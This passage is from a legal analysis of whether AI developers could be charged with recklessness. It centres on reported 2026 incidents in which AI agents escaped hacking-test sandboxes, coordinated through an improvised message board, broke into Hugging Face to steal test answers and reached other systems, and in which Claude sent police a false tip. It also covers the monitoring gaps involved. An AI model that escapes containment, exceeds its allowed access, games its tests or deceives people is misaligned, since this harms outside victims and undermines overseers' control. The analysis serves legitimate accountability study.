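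The investigators also counted more than 100 equipment problems on *Titan*'s expeditions in 2021 and 2022. Some were serious, but many had nothing to do with the hull. The bang and the changed readings after one dive were stronger evidence than all the other problems.

### Verdicts, pleas and decisions not to charge

None of these outcomes would bind the jury in an AI case. Ford was acquitted because twelve jurors in Indiana were not convinced by the evidence they were allowed to hear. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002) drew on interviews with 22 people 20 years later and concluded that the case had a lasting impact. That impact can't have come from the verdict as a precedent, because jury verdicts don't set legal precedent.

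A guilty plea is even harder to interpret. PG&E may have pleaded guilty because the evidence was overwhelming, but it was also trying to get out of bankruptcy by the end of that month. A long manslaughter trial would have been inconvenient, and the maximum fine was trivial for a company of its size.

We learn the least from a decision not to charge. Polk may have thought that Uber's managers were not reckless, or that they probably were but she couldn't prove it.

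Only Blankenship's case produced a ruling that other courts must follow. The ruling binds federal courts in five states and mainly concerns the meaning of "wilfully" in mine safety law.

### Whether the number of incidents tracks the outcome

| Case | Earlier incidents | What decision-makers knew | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | 27 deaths linked to rear-end crashes | Ford knew about the fuel tank by the time of its recall | Recall under way when the crash happened | Jury acquitted the company |
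| Camp Fire | More than 80 equipment fires a year; worn hooks or plates in 1987, 2011 and 2018 | Laboratory staff and some engineers knew about the wear, but prosecutors could not prove a case against any individual | No check of old hooks | Company pleaded guilty and paid a fine; no charges against individuals |
| Upper Big Branch | 549 violations in 2009 | The chief executive received daily reports and personal warnings | Pressed for more coal and cut staff | Jury convicted the chief executive of a misdemeanour |
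| Uber in Tempe | 37 crashes and incidents; 18 operators caught using phones | Top executives received a warning five days before the death | Tests continued | No charges against the company; operator pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| OceanGate | More than 100 equipment problems; a cracked hull; a loud bang | The chief executive knew about the crack and the bang | Replaced the first hull but kept diving after the bang | Possible referral for prosecution, had the chief executive survived |

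The figures in the table measure different things. A citation for a blocked air passage is not equivalent to a death in a burning car. Upper Big Branch and the Camp Fire, the two cases that ended in convictions over the disaster itself or over the safety violations that preceded it, both involved long records of trouble. But if the table ranked the cases by earlier deaths from the same fault, Ford, which the jury acquitted, would probably come first.

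The table's other columns are more helpful. Blankenship is the only executive in the table who went to prison. He had been warned personally, responded badly, and was convicted of a crime that did not require proof that he had caused the deaths. At PG&E, the knowledge was spread among too many people to convict any individual. Ford had begun to respond, and Uber could blame an inattentive operator. Rush seems to have had both the warnings and the power to act on them, but he died and could not be prosecuted.

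These explanations are partly guesses, since neither jurors nor prosecutors have to give full reasons. Five cases also can't show how often a company with a bad record is convicted. These cases are famous because people died and somebody investigated. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to follow every company with a comparable record, including the many that never had a disaster or attracted a prosecutor's attention.

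## Crimes an AI developer could be charged with

Recklessness is not a crime by itself, so prosecutors have to charge a specific offence, such as manslaughter or damaging a computer, and its wording determines what the defendant must have been reckless about. For the 2026 break-ins, finding an offence that fits may be harder than proving recklessness. The main federal hacking law requires someone to have broken in on purpose, and the best-known state crimes of recklessness cover death and injury rather than stolen passwords.

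By early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged a developer over the break-ins. States have used civil law instead. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company as a "public nuisance", asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

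California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A criminal prosecutor would have to specify which, because staff may have been reckless if they understood a sign and ignored it, but were negligent at most if they missed it.

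### The federal hacking law, word by word

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has been the main federal law against hacking since 1986. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2008) sets out three versions of the crime of damaging a computer:

| Provision | What the defendant must do | Mental state about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent |
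| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | None |

Only section 1030(a)(5)(B) mentions recklessness. Prosecutors would have little trouble with some of its terms. A "protected computer" is practically any computer connected to the internet, and access "without authorization" is easy to prove when an AI system has used stolen login details.

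"Damage" is a little harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), describes it as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An AI system that deletes files has caused damage, but only copying them may not count. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its system, so prosecutors could probably prove damage there.

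"Recklessly" applies to the damage. Suppose a hacker breaks into a company's server to look around, knowing her software might crash it. If it does, she can be guilty even though she hoped it wouldn't. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, it caused at least $5,000 of losses or damaged ten or more computers within a year. These numbers affect only the sentence, and prosecutors still have to prove she was reckless.

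The hacker also meant to get into the server, which is what "intentionally accesses" requires. When Congress passed the Act, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of an older hacking law, partly to protect people who open someone else's files by accident. Even section 1030(a)(5)(C), which requires no mental state about the damage, requires intentional access. An AI developer could be extremely reckless about what its system might damage and still not be guilty under either provision if nobody meant the system to enter another company's computers.

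### Whether anyone meant to break in

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think a charge is possible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they suggest prosecutors could argue that a developer showed reckless disregard of a known risk by switching off the safeguards of a system built to find and exploit software flaws while leaving it some connection to the internet. They advise companies to record the risk assessment and who approved it before reducing any safeguard. Such a record might show that managers took care, but it would also show that they knew about the danger.

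This argument helps to prove recklessness but does much less to prove intentional access, and the court decisions that the three lawyers cite don't solve that problem. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and unintentionally crashed thousands of computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had meant the program to get into computers without authorization, and the law at the time did not require intent to cause damage. The other decision is a civil one about a Porsche software update that allegedly caused unintended damage in customers' cars. Porsche, too, had meant its software to reach those cars, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its system contained.

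Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies were trying to hack anyone. He added that an AI agent might intend to break in, but it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company.

Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* took the agent's intent more seriously. It said that every element of a hacking offence seemed to be present, because the AI models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's computers. It cited two scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. But the article couldn't say whose intent this was, and it concluded that OpenAI and its staff had a very good case that they were not criminally responsible.

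A federal appeals court has since made it harder to rely on an AI's own intent. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant visits Amazon's website for its users. In August 2026 the judges ruled that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They held that the users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They limited their decision to the facts before them.

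When a developer tests its own system, there is no outside user, so the reasoning in the Amazon case might make the developer the one who accessed the victim's computer. That would help prosecutors prove that the developer accessed the computer, but not that it did so intentionally, since it may not have meant its system to go there.

Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if someone at the developer wanted the break-in, such as a manager who thought hacking a hospital would make a great demonstration. A harder case is an engineer who notices that her system has broken into a bank's computers and leaves it running to see what it does next. She did not intend the break-in but chose to let it continue, so a court would have to decide whether she intentionally accessed the bank's computers.

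Repeated incidents don't solve this problem. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who thinks that only the first company could say it didn't know its system might break in. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, another one is at least "knowing". He has a good point about awareness, but a company can know that its system could break in without knowing that it will. Even if the company knows that it will, it may not intend the break-in, just as a football coach knows that some players will get hurt during the season but doesn't intend to hurt them.

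Under the Justice Department's policy *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, federal prosecutors also will not charge anyone with access "without authorization" unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. That would rule out this charge against executives who first heard about a break-in days later. Prosecutors should also decline a case if the defendant was doing good-faith security research, and a developer would surely raise that defense. But the policy protects only research designed to avoid harming the public, and a system that steals test answers from Hugging Face is not researching Hugging Face's security. Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it.

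### Whether prosecutors would try

The federal government has not taken a clear position. An executive order in June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that." FBI Director Patel's plan to pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes would leave out a developer that was only reckless. The Associated Press reported that, by late September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

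Former federal prosecutors also disagree. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the U.S. attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its AI agents. If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Leonard Bailey, who ran a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at" a CFAA charge under current law. Bailey has the better argument about section 1030(a)(5)(B), because somebody must have intended the access, however reckless the testing was.

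Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). He said the defendant would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as going ahead despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would happen.

That requires much more than recklessness does under the *Model Penal Code*. Being substantially certain is close to what the Code calls acting knowingly. An executive who thinks a test has a one in ten chance of shutting down a hospital could easily be reckless, but would go free under Calo's standard because they are not substantially certain that it will.

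Above the Law doubted that OpenAI's test was reckless even in the ordinary sense. Developers routinely remove safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, which the article compared to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. The comparison is fair if the model can't get out of the test environment, but removing safeguards is much harder to justify if the developers know of a way out.

### When lives are at risk

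State homicide and endangerment laws avoid the problem of intentional access because they apply to a defendant who recklessly endangered or killed someone, whether or not anybody meant to enter a computer.

The developers have reported no deaths, so manslaughter does not apply. Reckless endangerment requires a danger of death or serious injury. Password theft can cost the victim money, but it does not normally create that danger.

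A prosecutor might reply that the system could just as easily have attacked a hospital. The Code's endangerment offence gives this argument some support because it covers conduct that "may place" another person in danger, but the prosecutor would still need evidence that lives were at risk. The system hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to its test, and there was no obvious reason for it to search a hospital's computers for them.

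An endangerment charge would fit better if a developer tested a hacking system on a network that also ran medical equipment, and an engineer had warned that the system might switch the equipment off. The engineer's manager might be guilty of endangerment for starting the test, even if the equipment kept working. If the equipment failed and a patient died, the charge could be manslaughter.

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says he thinks prosecutors should be ready to use existing laws in such cases. He does not trust the federal government to act and looks to the states instead. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies clinical trial data so that a dangerous drug gets approved, and one that wrecks a bank's records beyond repair. He argues that executives who push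 ahead without the necessary safeguards should know they might go to prison, because they are choosing to endanger other people for profit and the threat would make them more careful.

The traffic and drug examples could support manslaughter charges if someone died and prosecutors could prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. The bank example could not, because nobody's life is in danger. Baker also concedes that each of these disasters is extremely unlikely, which a defence lawyer could cite. He argues that there may be millions of possible disasters, so one of them is fairly likely. That might show that a whole testing programme was dangerous, but it would be weaker evidence that an executive knew her own test might cause fatal crashes.

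Baker compares testing without proper safeguards to drunk driving. The comparison is a better argument for a new law than for a prosecution under existing law, because legislatures made drunk driving a crime in itself, and no general American law does the same for testing a dangerous AI system without safeguards.

A less familiar offence in the Code may fit more closely. It punishes a person who recklessly causes a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas or any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Recklessly risking such a catastrophe is a lesser crime. Because the offence covers damage as well as injury, prosecutors might use it against a developer whose system destroyed the records of hundreds of banks. A break-in at one company would probably be too small. Only some states, including Pennsylvania, have adopted a version of it.

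### Florida's case for treating a chatbot as an accomplice

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured five. State prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. His office demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to hurt people, and charts showing who was in charge.

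Uthmeier relies on a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But accomplices generally have to want the crime to succeed. As Just Security explains, knowing about it and doing nothing is not enough. Recklessness would not be enough either.

Even a long series of warnings may prove only that a company knew what some customers were doing, not that it intended to help them. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned FedEx about such pharmacies, and that it had kept shipping for some of them even after their operators were arrested. The department dropped the charges four days into the trial without explaining why. Just Security suggests that FedEx's intent was hard to prove because it had given the pharmacies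 the same service as everyone else. OpenAI could likewise argue that it treated the gunman like any other user.

In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would avoid the problem. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that a company would be liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that took part in a crime. The plan is aimed at companies with "practical control" over things like a product's training and safety settings. They could face heavy fines, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in Florida.

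As CBS News describes the plan, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about a risk. The main objection is that a company could be convicted even after taking every sensible precaution. It is also unclear when a chatbot has "broken the law", as Uthmeier put it, since most crimes require a mental state and there is no consensus on whether a chatbot can have one. The legislature can't consider the plan before March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session.

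### A shield that recklessness would remove

Illinois bill SB 3444, *AI Model Safety* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect the developer of an advanced AI model from civil liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that critical harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Oddly, if a developer's carelessness killed 50 people, their families could sue the developer for negligence in the usual way, but if it killed 150, the developer could be protected.

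OpenAI supports the bill, and Anthropic opposes it. OpenAI told Wired that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill sets the bar "very low" for developers. She said that companies that do highly dangerous things often have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused such harm intentionally.

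Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, particularly under the lower standard of proof in a civil suit. But under the bill, victims would still receive nothing if the developer had negligently overlooked the danger. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

### Making the developer prove that it was careful

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new crime that would not require prosecutors to prove a mental state. They would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it, so the crime would cover harm caused during internal tests. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

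Slabe adapted this from a British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He describes his version as, in substance, a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove it was not negligent. He argues that the company should bear this burden because it has the evidence about its own safeguards.

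Suppose an AI system gets past a broken filter and shuts down a hospital. The company would have to explain why the filter was broken and what it had done to find such faults. Prosecutors would not need to find an engineer who had known about the fault. This would remove the problem of knowledge scattered among many employees, which made it hard to charge anyone at PG&E over the Camp Fire.

The drawback is that the company would be convicted if the evidence about its precautions was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court has sometimes let legislatures make defendants prove a defence, as in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), so courts might uphold the law. But they could instead decide that the real crime is carelessness and that the prosecution must prove it.

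Slabe mentions an American precedent, a federal crime to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. That crime requires a wilful failure, so it is a weaker precedent for a law that requires no proof of the company's mental state.

### Treating the AI like an employee

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's break-in would produce something like an indictment with a confession. A company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits, but the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee.

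Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would change that. Under his proposal, as Slabe describes it, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controlled the system and benefited from what it did. Nobody at the company would need to have known about the danger. Courts would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct.

Slabe objects that such a pattern might be difficult and expensive to prove, and that good safeguards would not affect the company's guilt. A court that inferred a guilty mind from repeated harm would also have to account for how many tests the developer had run. Otherwise, it would in effect be counting incidents.

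The benefit requirement could also be a problem for prosecutors. OpenAI's system stole the answers to the test it was taking, which made the results useless to OpenAI. Prosecutors could argue that the company benefited from the testing programme as a whole, but courts might want a closer connection between the theft and the benefit.

### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a new government department to police the AI industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.

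Under a ban, jurors would not have to weigh the danger of building such a system against the reasons for building it, as they must when deciding whether a developer was reckless. The mental state prosecutors had to prove would depend on the penalties Congress chose. If Congress made breaking the ban a serious crime without naming a mental state, courts would probably require prosecutors to prove that the defendants knew what they were building.

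That could be hard to prove, because developers often don't know how capable a system is until they have trained and tested it. The law would also need to define superintelligence clearly enough for engineers to know in advance whether building a system would be illegal. A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins, since an AI system can hack into a company without surpassing people at almost everything.

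## The AI incidents of 2026 measured against each element

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI published its own account in August, outside investigators studied how its AI agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves, often with tools such as a web browser) behaved, and California set out its allegations in a lawsuit in November. The record is detailed enough to compare with each part of the definition of recklessness, but it is weakest on what particular people knew, which is what a prosecutor would most need to prove.

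### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

OpenAI spent the spring and summer training new models and testing how well they could hack. For many of these runs, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, so the company has admitted them.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. It also saw agents using the internet without permission.
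- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** Agents had overloaded an internal service and knocked it out the night before. Staff discovered that agents had also taken control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and added restrictions.
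- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **July 8 to 13:** Agents got back onto the internet on the first day and broke into Hugging Face from July 11.
- **July 19 to 21:** An alert led staff to the agents. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company, and a day later they told the public.

The alert came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. By then, KQED reported, Hugging Face had detected the attack, shut it down by itself and announced it.

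The California Attorney General gives a different account, in which OpenAI claimed it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference affects how good OpenAI's monitoring looks. But in both accounts, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody could have consciously let it continue. A charge of recklessness would have to rest on an earlier decision, most likely the one to resume testing on July 7.

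Investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but the account of what its staff knew still depends largely on what the company has said.

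### Incidents elsewhere

There were warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet. On July 20 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

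In June an OpenAI agent also got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

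In July one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. That month Anthropic described other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

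Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their systems, but a disclosure shows only that an incident happened, not what anyone knew beforehand. Far more is public about what OpenAI's staff knew, so OpenAI is easier to compare with the legal definition, but that doesn't mean it behaved worse.

### What the states and the nonprofits allege

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August. Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused the company of having "unleashed" an experimental model, and Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* referred to a model that OpenAI had "released". Both words are imprecise, because OpenAI was trying to contain the model. A developer that deliberately releases a model has a different state of mind from one that relies on inadequate containment, and the second may be reckless, negligent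 or neither.

California went furthest. It subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It wants OpenAI to change how it tests its models and each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

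The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The claim that OpenAI admitted this comes from California, and the figure in the attorney general's press release is "at least 80". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not contest the number in the statement quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

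OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face incident, which Bonta counts among the 80. If all 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October are also among the 80, about 60 were still unpublished then. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, incorrectly described all of these incidents as undisclosed, and reported an allegation that agents had reached employee records and other personal data in several of them.

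Four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same month, asking a court to freeze the training and deployment of AI models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the false police tip, and an incident in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also cite reports that developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of similar events.

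No court had ruled on either complaint by early December. Both are civil cases, so even a win for California would not show that anyone at OpenAI was criminally reckless.

### One break-in or 17,600 actions

These totals differ so much partly because nobody has agreed on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face alone can be counted as very different numbers of incidents, depending on the definition.

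| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Break-ins at Hugging Face | 1 |
| Outside services the agents exploited, including Hugging Face | 2 |
| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran their own code | 41 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board from July 7 to 13 | About 1,200 |
| Attacking actions | About 17,600 |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 |

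The figures for agents come from Greenblatt, those for services and servers from OpenAI, and the number of actions from California's complaint. The number of messages comes from Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), which puts the number of agents on the message board in the thousands. Axios may have been counting over a longer period, because agents had used message boards since May.

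Under a law that called any developer with ten incidents reckless, OpenAI would be at a tenth of the threshold if the attack counted as one incident, and at 1,760 times the threshold if each action counted. Each figure could be useful for some purpose. A regulator might want the number of victims, and an engineer studying how the agents cooperated would want the number of agents.

None of these counts measures human decisions, which are what recklessness is about. No one at OpenAI approved the agents' 17,600 actions one by one. OpenAI's account includes far fewer human decisions: staff left this kind of test without a monitoring system they used elsewhere, let a test continue on June 27, and resumed testing on July 7. The 80 incidents in California's complaint may also reflect far fewer than 80 decisions.

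### What anyone knew on July 7

A prosecutor could make the decision to resume testing look very bad. In May, one team had seen agents using the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27, on-call staff had connected suspicious activity to a hacking test. On July 5, others had found that agents controlled an internal service. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

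Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they used. That helps to show that people at OpenAI had thought about this type of accident, but not that whoever approved the restart had.

The defence would answer that before resuming the tests, OpenAI staff had removed the agents' access, blocked the routes they knew about and reported a flaw to the company that made the software. An engineer could honestly have believed that these steps were enough, and under *Farmer*, the prison case, that belief can be a defence even if it was unsound.

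OpenAI also maintains that the leaders who dealt with the July 5 problem did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. If so, the knowledge was divided, much as in the example of the engineer who knew about a broken filter and the manager who scheduled the test. One team knew about the unauthorised internet use, and another knew about the damaged service. In courts that reject collective knowledge, prosecutors would have to find one person who knew enough to see the danger to outsiders and let the tests continue.

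The staff on call on June 27 are candidates, since they had traced the activity to its source and knew about the message board. But the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, so they might have thought the worst outcome was cleanup work for their colleagues. A prosecutor would want to see their messages from that day and find out who approved the restart and what that person had read.

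OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether the earlier signs called for action. The company wrote in its blog post that, with hindsight, some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote that they "could have". The blog post comes closer to admitting a mistake, but neither account admits recklessness, because a person can fail to react to a warning without understanding it.

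Bonta's complaint for California leaves a similar gap. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. Foreseeability, meaning that a sensible person would have seen the attack coming, is a test for negligence. The sentence alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, but not that it knew the environment was flawed. Elsewhere the state alleges that OpenAI continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, which is closer to recklessness if the right people had seen that evidence.

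An expert who took part in the outside investigation, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called what happened "an absolutely wild incident" and listed what had surprised them. The defence could use this to argue that OpenAI's staff could not have expected the attack. This argument would be stronger if the surprise was that the agents attacked another company at all, rather than how they organised themselves once they were out.

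The June break-in at the Australian portal, and the other cases from May and June that OpenAI published later, count as evidence that OpenAI was aware of the danger by July only if somebody had noticed them by then.

### What July changed

After July 21, people at every major AI developer had good reason to know that agents could leave a hacking test and attack an unrelated company. METR had by then documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported about a week later. By the start of September, according to Axios, developers could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments, and researchers doubted that better security alone would solve the problem.

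An engineer who ran a similar test in September could hardly claim that the risk had never occurred to her. She could still deny knowing that her own test was dangerous, but that defence would have to rest on her precautions, such as a sealed network, a weaker model or a monitoring system that had caught every escape in trials.

OpenAI's position changed most. In an August 26 post, it called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that, without proper safeguards, its agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". In a trial over a later break-in by OpenAI's agents, a prosecutor would probably show the jury that post early on.

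### Harm done and harm possible

The known harm from these incidents is limited. OpenAI's agents took passwords, some private data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. The Australian prime minister thought the direct effects of the Medicare incident were minor. The developers have reported no deaths or injuries.

California warns in its complaint that agents could go on to interfere with power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks. Possible harm counts only if there is some probability that it will occur, and agents looking for test answers had little reason to attack a hospital.

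The agents could cause damage without aiming to, though. On July 4 they knocked out one of OpenAI's own services by overloading it. The outage is the best evidence in the record that agents searching for something harmless could shut down a system people rely on, and OpenAI's responders knew about it before testing resumed. The defence could reply that the service was part of the agents' working environment, and that no one had seen them do the same to an outside system.

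How substantial the risk was depends on the charge. If the charge concerns damage to other people's computers, the events of May and June suggest that the risk was considerable, unless the repairs had reduced it. If it concerns danger to life, a prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as signs that the agents had already been probing medical systems. The total of 80 incidents does not help answer either question until OpenAI reveals how many tests it ran and which of them resembled this one.

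### Whether the test was worth the risk

There are good reasons to test how well an AI system can hack. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before its public release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that models with these skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. A company that released such models without testing them would take a different and possibly larger risk.

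The defence can also explain why OpenAI removed safeguards for the test. A model that refuses to attack anything will score low even if it is very good at hacking, so its score would not measure its ability.

A prosecutor would point out that the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The usual argument that testing makes a product safer for customers applies less directly to a prototype. It still applies in part, because a prototype can show what the next product will be able to do, and because OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not just a prototype and to which Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity.

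The harder question for OpenAI is whether it could have learned the same things more safely. It already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI used this software on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI concedes that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

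That matters because monitoring, unlike a filter that blocks attacks, need not change the model's score. OpenAI could have removed the safeguards that interfered with the measurement and kept the monitoring. Not monitoring these tests saved computing power and staff time, which are weak reasons to accept a serious risk to outsiders, if anyone at OpenAI recognised the risk and made that choice. Perhaps nobody thought of extending the monitoring to these tests. The defence could also point to the words "current version", since the software that OpenAI had in July might have performed worse.

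Other precautions would have involved more of a trade-off. In a test that OpenAI designed after the attack, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But the added instructions might also have hidden abilities that the original test was meant to reveal. OpenAI could also have let agents stop when a task looked impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the original test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Letting agents struggle with them for days had no obvious benefit, though a tester may need a task that no model has solved yet to spot a new ability.

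### Company rules and rivals' habits

According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous, robust monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. OpenAI admits that its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests. The two sides could argue at length about whether the policy required them there.

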